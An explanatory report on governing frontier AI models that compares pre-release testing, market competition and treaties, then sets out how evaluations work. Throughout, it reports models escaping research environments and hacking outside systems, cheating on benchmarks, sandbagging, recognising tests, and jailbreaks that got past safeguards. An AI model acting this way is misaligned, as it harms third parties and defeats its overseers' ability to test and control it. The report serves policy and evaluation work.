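# Governing frontier AI: independent testing before release, market competition and arms-control agreements

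## Frontier models, their risks and the three proposals

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and search a computer network for weaknesses, and only a few companies have the money and computing power to build one. By 2026, politicians, researchers and the companies' own chief executives were arguing over who should decide when a model is safe enough to release. Most of their answers fall into three groups. The first is to have an independent body test models before release. The second is to rely on competition between developers, backed by ordinary law, to penalize careless developers. The third is for states to bind one another through agreements modeled on nuclear arms control.

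### From training to release

A developer makes a model by training it. Software passes huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers slightly at each step until the network's output comes close to what the developer wants. The final numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Nobody can tell what the model will do by reading its weights. Lyons (2026) points out in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters interacting over an almost unlimited range of inputs. People therefore learn what a model can do mainly by trying it.

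No natural boundary separates a frontier model from the one just below it, so every rule needs a threshold. The threshold may be a score on standard tests or an amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run.

Developers usually release a model by letting customers send it requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers. A developer can withdraw a model released this way. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access. It restored Fable 5 around the start of July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights themselves. Anyone can then download, run and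 share them, and the developer can't recall the copies even if ordered to.

A company uses a model itself before releasing it, and sometimes without ever releasing it. This internal deployment is already extensive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. A developer can also limit a release to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model Mythos Preview from the public because its own tests had shown that the model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. It gave access only to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences.

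Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases or uses it. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing for the government, and in Britain the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the new agreements, developers may hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, the protections built into a model, such as a refusal to help with an attack, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers want to examine both a model's abilities and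 its safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal.

### Why outsiders want a say

Economists call a harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as smoke from a factory, an externality. The harms that people fear most from frontier models are largely externalities. A customer who gets bad answers from a model can switch to another supplier, but a hospital that loses its records to an attacker who used the model doesn't have that option, because it isn't the developer's customer.

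Amodei wants compulsory tests for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control (an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it), and automated research that could speed up the other three. He regards the cyber risk as already present and thinks the biological one may soon follow. He also expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage, because the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts the cyber concern but argues that its root is the insecure code and outdated infrastructure that critical systems already run on, and that the right response is to repair them. That may well be the best remedy for software, but it does not change who is harmed while the repairs go on, and there is no comparable way to patch against a new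 pathogen.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident showed that frontier models can harm third parties during research, when no rule about release would apply. OpenAI afterwards paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Within a few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI announced serious containment failures of their own, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*. UK AISI is a government tester, which suggests that testing can itself cause harm.

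Outsiders also lack information, because they can examine a model before release only if the developer lets them. Lyons takes Mythos Preview as evidence that companies police themselves, since Anthropic found the danger through its own tests and acted without being required to. But everyone else depended on Anthropic's tests and candour. If the company had tested less carefully or kept quiet, no outsider could have corrected it.

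### The three options

Under independent testing, someone other than the developer tests a finished model before its public release. The tester may be a government office, a private company with a government licence, or a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded private body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. In the mildest version, the tester only reports its findings. In the strictest, no one may release the model until it has passed, a rule known as a release gate. The appeal is that an outsider can find dangers before they cause harm and has no sales that depend on the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise than an internal review, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what the assessors intend.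 Opponents also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates.

Market competition under ordinary law requires no independent testing before release. Developers release models they judge to be ready, and if they are wrong, customers leave and injured people sue. Lyons argues that companies know their own models best and have reputations to protect. Lawsuits give them another reason to be careful, and each case provides information about which capabilities and design choices cause real injury, so industry standards can grow out of experience. Amodei, who favours regulation, concedes much of this, citing the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, which is little help if the injury is an epidemic, and the victims of an externality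 are not the customers whose departure would hurt the developer.

National regulators have little power over foreign developers. Castro cites this as a reason to oppose American pre-approval, since other countries will keep producing frontier models and open-weight models from abroad will be available online whatever American companies have to do. Supporters of a treaty cite it as the reason to involve other governments. States would promise one another to limit or test certain models and would accept some form of verification so that each could check that the others comply. The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest on verification. Inspectors can examine an enrichment plant, but companies train frontier models inside data centres that give outsiders little view of the work, as SiliconANGLE observes, and a laboratory could break the rules in secret.

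A country could adopt all three at once. Several of the plans that appeared in 2026 mix them.

### How the proposals met in summer 2026

Mythos Preview set off the public argument. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and he compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. Free-market writers objected the same month. Lyons, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that a certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security" because a language model, unlike a drug, does not have fixed chemical properties. Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, predicted that requiring companies to get permission would turn technical decisions into political ones. The order President Trump issued in June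 made federal review voluntary.

The heads of three leading developers then published plans within five weeks. On 10 June Amodei asked for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block a release. On 1 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times* and named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among his models. He had told a summit earlier in the year that the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. The IAEA is a limited precedent, because it policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union went on building up their arsenals. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Such a body writes test protocols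 and may also run the tests. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as the industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model.

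All three men wanted outside scrutiny before a model reaches the public, rules for only the few most powerful models, and the United States in the lead. They disagreed about whether government should have the last word, according to a comparison of the plans in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios also raises suspicion about the companies asking for certification, because they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it, which start-ups and open-source developers lack.

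David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, pressed that suspicion hardest. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, and in August he dismissed the proposed agency as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He wrote that models would have to wait for approval while China accepted no such constraint. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to favour rules that burden the frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. In a manifesto published the same month, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed instead that regulators get access to models earlier in development, so that they could act without delaying the release. He also defended open weights as a check on the concentration of power (Frazier, 2026, *Manifesto Destiny*).

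Meanwhile, the government was already controlling releases without a law written for that purpose. It used an export control to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, and soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes an FDA for AI. But he considers the improvised system worse in some respects, because a formal agency would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, and he wants Congress to legislate. By July the dispute was more about whether the rules would be public than about whether the government would intervene.

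### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no American law requires developers to pass a test before releasing a model. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Executive Order 14409 lets companies submit frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, and it rules out compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, however, thinks the scheme has been "voluntary" in name only since the June export controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes a separate accord between the government and the leading companies as nonbinding. The companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency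 about safety procedures and incidents. The European Union goes further. Its AI Act sets obligations and penalties that the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August. No treaty limits which models a state may train or release, and international agreements "seem years away", according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

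### Six questions for any arrangement

Someone who has to choose between these options, or combine them, can put the same six questions to each.

1. Does it detect danger? When Congress gave the FDA its task, scientists had more or less settled how to run a drug trial. An AI tester has to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time", as Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, tells Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*. She adds that once a test becomes a gate, developers start training their models to pass it. A court learns of a danger by another route, from the injury.

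2. Can it stop a release? A warning that a developer may ignore is worth less than a power to block, and for open-weight models a power that arrives after publication is worth almost nothing.

3. Is it independent of those it judges? Industry money is the familiar worry. Political control is another. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff at the US testing office, by then under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had received a request to report informally to a White House office, a story carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

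4. Whom does it miss? Foreign developers are one gap. Internal deployment is another: many of the most worrying risks come from the use of models inside the companies, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in remarks that Encode reproduces, and barriers to release do nothing about those. A review can also miss whole kinds of harm. The federal one covers only cyber risk, according to Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, in the same conversation with Klonick and colleagues.

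5. How fast is it? Developers often measure the time between models in months, and Castro sets against this the five to nine years that the FAA takes over the safety review of a new aircraft. Hassabis would have the tests themselves revised about every quarter.

6. What does it cost, and who pays? An established company can absorb the expense of a pre-release review more easily than a start-up can, as Lyons argues, so a rule for safety may also thin out the competition. Delay has a price too. It keeps useful models from the public and, on Toner's account, lengthens the period in which a company has an advanced model that no independent expert can examine. An arrangement without any review has its own bill, which goes to whoever suffers the harm.

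## Deciding which models must be tested, and when

A testing rule can base its threshold on training compute, benchmark scores or the developer's revenue, and it also needs a deadline for the developer to hand over a covered model. Only benchmark scores directly reflect what a model can do, but a benchmark threshold is the hardest to set in advance. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state's governor that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary tools". They wanted lawmakers to be able to change the measure as well as the cutoff.

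### Training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data used to train it can estimate its training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

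6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

(Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

This model would be far above the EU's compute threshold and 4% below California's. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* keeps that figure. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). A little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP of this later training would put the model above California's threshold.

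The main advantage of compute as a measure is that developers know early how much they will use, because they allocate computing capacity before a training run begins. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. There may be no finished model to test at that stage.

But compute is only a proxy for ability. Ordinary models cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, and better training methods let developers build dangerous models below it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model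 threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Commission must by law amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists it as "currently under review". Raising it would cut paperwork, but more of the efficiently trained models would then fall below it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one, opens another gap. The new model gains some of the older one's ability without the cost of developing it from scratch, and its compute total does not include the compute that went into the older model. The EU's guidelines partly address this by counting a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it was one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). That is little help when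 the larger model belongs to a competitor, as in two unproven allegations against Chinese developers. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

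Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work for longer. UK AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so one attempt by the 400-billion-parameter model would use about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model, and it isn't included in any training threshold.

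### Benchmark scores and revenue

A benchmark is a set of tasks that yields a score. Under Hassabis's published plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" once it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the standards body chose and updated. This rule could cover a distilled or unusually efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But someone would have to run the benchmarks on a model to learn whether it must be tested, so in practice the standards body would need a short, inexpensive screening test for every developer anywhere near the frontier.

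It also has to decide whether the score that triggers testing should rise as the best models improve. If it does, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview will eventually fall below the threshold, although it will be just as capable of an attack. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need further laws. A threshold fixed at a particular level of dangerous ability avoids this problem, but it will cover more developers every year.

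Benchmarks quickly become outdated. At the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began solving some of the tasks within months, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has since solved some too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then exceeded both trends. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years on a single set of benchmarks for much the same reason.

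Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, cheated when the security company Irregular tested it. Cheating can raise a model's score above a threshold that its real ability would not reach. A developer hoping to avoid review has an incentive to keep the score just below the threshold, although Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige. He wants the standards body eventually to write tests that developers have not seen.

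The US order of June 2026 goes further and makes the benchmark classified. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that agencies are to measure models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which of them count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also leaves developers unsure whether the rule will cover them and prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is sensible. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that is dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

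Revenue is the easiest figure to check but has the least to do with danger. California uses it alongside a compute threshold. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about a new model, but heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but also well-funded laboratories that have not started selling anything or that give their models away.

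The EU's combination looks like the best of the current designs. A model that crosses the compute line is presumed to be covered, but its developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Officials can therefore use compute as an early warning and base the final decision on the model's abilities. The weakness is that they may not learn about a dangerous model below the line, because its developer doesn't have to report it.

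### When to test

Testing a model during training gives the earliest warning, while the developer can still change course, but an unfinished model may lack abilities it will gain later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The company wrote that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Testing only the base model could not have revealed those gains.

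Testing before internal deployment would address the kind of danger that appeared in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a research environment. Present law does little at this stage. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their own assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but no outsider has to test the models. A testing rule would need a trigger, because companies produce many experimental versions and no tester could examine them all. One possible trigger is the decision to "use it extensively internally", which California's SB 53 already requires developers to review.

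The June order and Hassabis's plan both provide for a review of up to 30 days before release. By then the model is close to its final form, so the results should apply to what customers will get. But CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out, and at that pace a developer would have only about a week to fix whatever the testers found. The company may also have been using the model internally for months by the time of the review.

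A single test before release misses later changes. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial. GLM-5.3 shows how much can change while the base model stays the same. A regulator could require retesting after added training compute or a jump in benchmark scores. Those triggers would miss improvements that come from better tools or longer running times, but periodic retesting would catch them.

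Testing on any single date would leave gaps. The schedule with the fewest gaps would require developers to give notice when they plan a training run, and testers to run the main test before extensive internal use and shorter checks before release and after each major update. This would take far more testers than a single review before release.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Testers have to examine an open-weight model before the developer publishes it. Afterwards, the developer can no longer monitor use or ban users, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

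UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

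Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compare general ability.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
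| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Average, citing Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (US) | General | 177 days |

The figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The days are counted from the closed model's public release, but Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their actual lead is probably longer.

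Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where American and British testers have no authority. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then published the weights. In August Z.ai, which had itself warned of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, held back that model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic,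 a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Hassabis would reach foreign developers through the American market. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. This could work for business use, because a government can forbid a hosting company or a bank to use an untested model. A foreign developer that wants such customers then has a reason to submit its model before publishing the weights. Many companies use open-weight models through hosting services. One of these, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, which is twice the volume that passed through OpenAI's own service for developers at the end of March.

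The same rule would have little effect on a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them on private machines. A ban on open weights, which Mozilla says Washington debated and declined in summer 2026, would have little effect on such a criminal either. Against these users, the main benefit of testing closed models is advance notice. If testers find a new hacking ability in a closed model and defenders get immediate access to that model, they have perhaps four to seven months to repair their systems before an open-weight model has the same ability. A review that also delays the defenders' access uses up part of that time.

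## Testing a model and reading the result

A pre-deployment evaluation judges whether a model makes a feared harm more likely. The testers choose tasks, agree with the developer on what they may see, try to draw out the model's best performance, attack its safeguards and watch what it does when a task gives it an incentive to break the rules. Mistakes in this process understate a model's danger more often than they overstate it.

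### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

"Cyberattack" is too vague to test. Testers need a specific scenario, such as "a criminal with little training uses the model to take over a company's network", to decide how much help the model should get, which tools it may use and what counts as success.

Testers can't let the model attack a real company, so they choose tasks that stand in for an attack. A common choice in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data (the "flag") from a simulated network. Scoring is simple, since the model either gets the flag or doesn't. UK AISI uses both short tasks, which isolate single skills and are easy to repeat, and long simulations, which show whether a model can combine those skills into a whole attack.

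UK AISI also tests abilities in chemistry and biology, where the tasks are less like the real harm than in cyber tests. Testers can't ask a model for a pathogen and then see whether it spreads, so they use questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work, and then argue that a good performance would carry over. Cyber tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. They can overstate the danger if nobody is defending the simulated network, which makes it easier to take over, and understate it because a real criminal could help the model past a step where it gets stuck.

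### How much the testers may see

The developer controls the model, so the testers have to negotiate access. More access lets them answer harder questions.

| Access | What testers can do with it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Test the model and its safeguards together, as a customer meets them | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| A version without safeguards | Measure the ability itself | Why the model acted as it did |
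| The model's written reasoning | Look for signs of cheating or of suspicion that this is a test | Anything the model didn't write down |
| The weights | Train the model further and examine the calculations inside it | What many of those calculations mean |

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces for itself while working on a problem. It is useful but can mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cyber tests. It called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that assessment in September after a longer investigation. Its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence the models saw and examined activity inside their neural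 networks. They concluded that the written reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model continue its task.

Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate programs that screen for cyberattacks. It found that these would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined in depth. This is reassuring about the product, but a tester who could only query the product would not have learned what the underlying model would do without the classifiers.

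### Drawing out the model's best performance

To find out what a model can do, testers give it software tools, try different instructions, and allow it plenty of tokens and repeated attempts. They call this elicitation. A criminal may have months to learn how to get the most from a model, so a test with one plain instruction and a short time limit will understate the danger.

Repetition matters a good deal. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

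1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The higher figure matters for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one for an attacker whose first failure alerts the victim. A score is hard to interpret unless the testers also report how many attempts they allowed.

A model may also underperform strategically, or "sandbag", on a test. UK AISI found in 2025 that models can sometimes do this when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Several generations of models have appeared since that finding.

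Cheating distorts scores in the other direction. UK AISI built an automated monitor to detect it, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one cyber test, the institute had accidentally made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The score alone would have shown only a failed task, so a person, or at least software, has to check the transcripts.

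### Testing safeguards and behaviour

Once the testers know what the model can do, they try to get the same help from the version customers will use. One common measure is how long specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. By the end of 2025, UK AISI's specialists needed several hours to find one, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Expert time is a better measure than the percentage of requests refused, because an attacker searches for one request that works and can then reuse and share it.

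Behaviour is separate from ability. A model may be able to attack a hospital but never do so unless asked, or it may do damage nobody asked for during an ordinary task. To test behaviour, evaluators set a task that is easiest to finish by breaking a rule, and count how often the model breaks it. After its incidents, Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30% is, because both newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

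### Two government evaluations from July 2026

The testers' final verdict is of little use unless they state how uncertain it is. The assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, show how much the wording of a verdict matters.

UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated network attack. With only 70 tasks, a model that solves about half of them has a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way, so a small lead over another model may be luck. UK AISI sensibly gave the gap as a range, put less weight on the network result, and said in which direction its methods probably erred. CAISI's similar estimate adds some confidence, although the two offices work together closely and could miss the same problems.

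The two offices called their joint assessment of Kimi K3 "preliminary", and it rests on less evidence. The model completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The assessment therefore shows that Kimi K3 can carry out the simulated attack, but gives only a very rough estimate of how often it would succeed.

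That justified a warning, but it would not have been enough to compare Kimi K3 with a similar model or to decide whether an update had made it more dangerous.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers run 300 trials and the model never does anything harmful. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^300. The largest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

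(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The testers can rule out a failure rate much above 1%, but not 1% itself. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

As a rule of thumb, a model that passes n trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Automated tests can reach that number when each trial is a short question, but not when it is a long piece of work. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours each, and 300 runs of 34 hours, one after another, would take 425 days. Testers can run many at once, but only if someone supplies the computing power.

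The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and this is the weaker assumption. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs in total, or about one run in 23,500. A sample of 300 would very probably have contained none. Yet when Anthropic recreated the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong, the harmful behaviour appeared about 80% of the time. The behaviour had been rare because it requires an uncommon situation, in which the task has no permitted solution and there are mixed signals about whether the setting is real. Anthropic had never tested that combination. More trials of the old kind would have narrowed its confidence interval but brought it no closer to finding the problem.

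For the same reason, a test is better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. One success, once the testers have ruled out cheating, proves that the model can do the task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools, too few tokens or too few attempts. For example, if Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network was 10%, ten attempts would have produced no successes about 35% of the time, and the two governments might have reported that the model could not complete the attack. They would have needed 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 2.9 billion tokens.

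Testers who report finding no dangerous ability should also describe how they looked for it. Readers need to know which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards it had, how long they had access, how many attempts they made, and whether they think a determined attacker could do better. A regulator can also add a safety margin by treating a model that comes close to completing a dangerous task as able to complete it, on the assumption that someone with more time will get it to succeed.

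### Too little time or access

Government testers work to short deadlines, at most 30 days under the US order and no more than a week for Kimi K3. A tester with so little time will usually run the standard tests and skip designing new ones, which is slow but might have exposed a problem like Mythos 5's.

Sometimes the testers get no access at all. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The institute got a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. But when the developer chooses which models to submit, we can't conclude that outsiders have tested frontier models in general.

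The terms that Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, are a better example to follow. METR is investigating the incidents independently. It can see transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

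Those terms are for an inquiry after something has gone wrong, and requiring eight weeks for every release would be a heavy demand when new models arrive every few months. Testers could gain much of that time by starting earlier. If they have already worked with an earlier version, they can build their tasks and learn how to get good results from the model before the final version arrives, then use the last weeks to check what has changed. If they still run out of time, they should say so in the verdict, as the two governments did when they called the Kimi K3 assessment preliminary.

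### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

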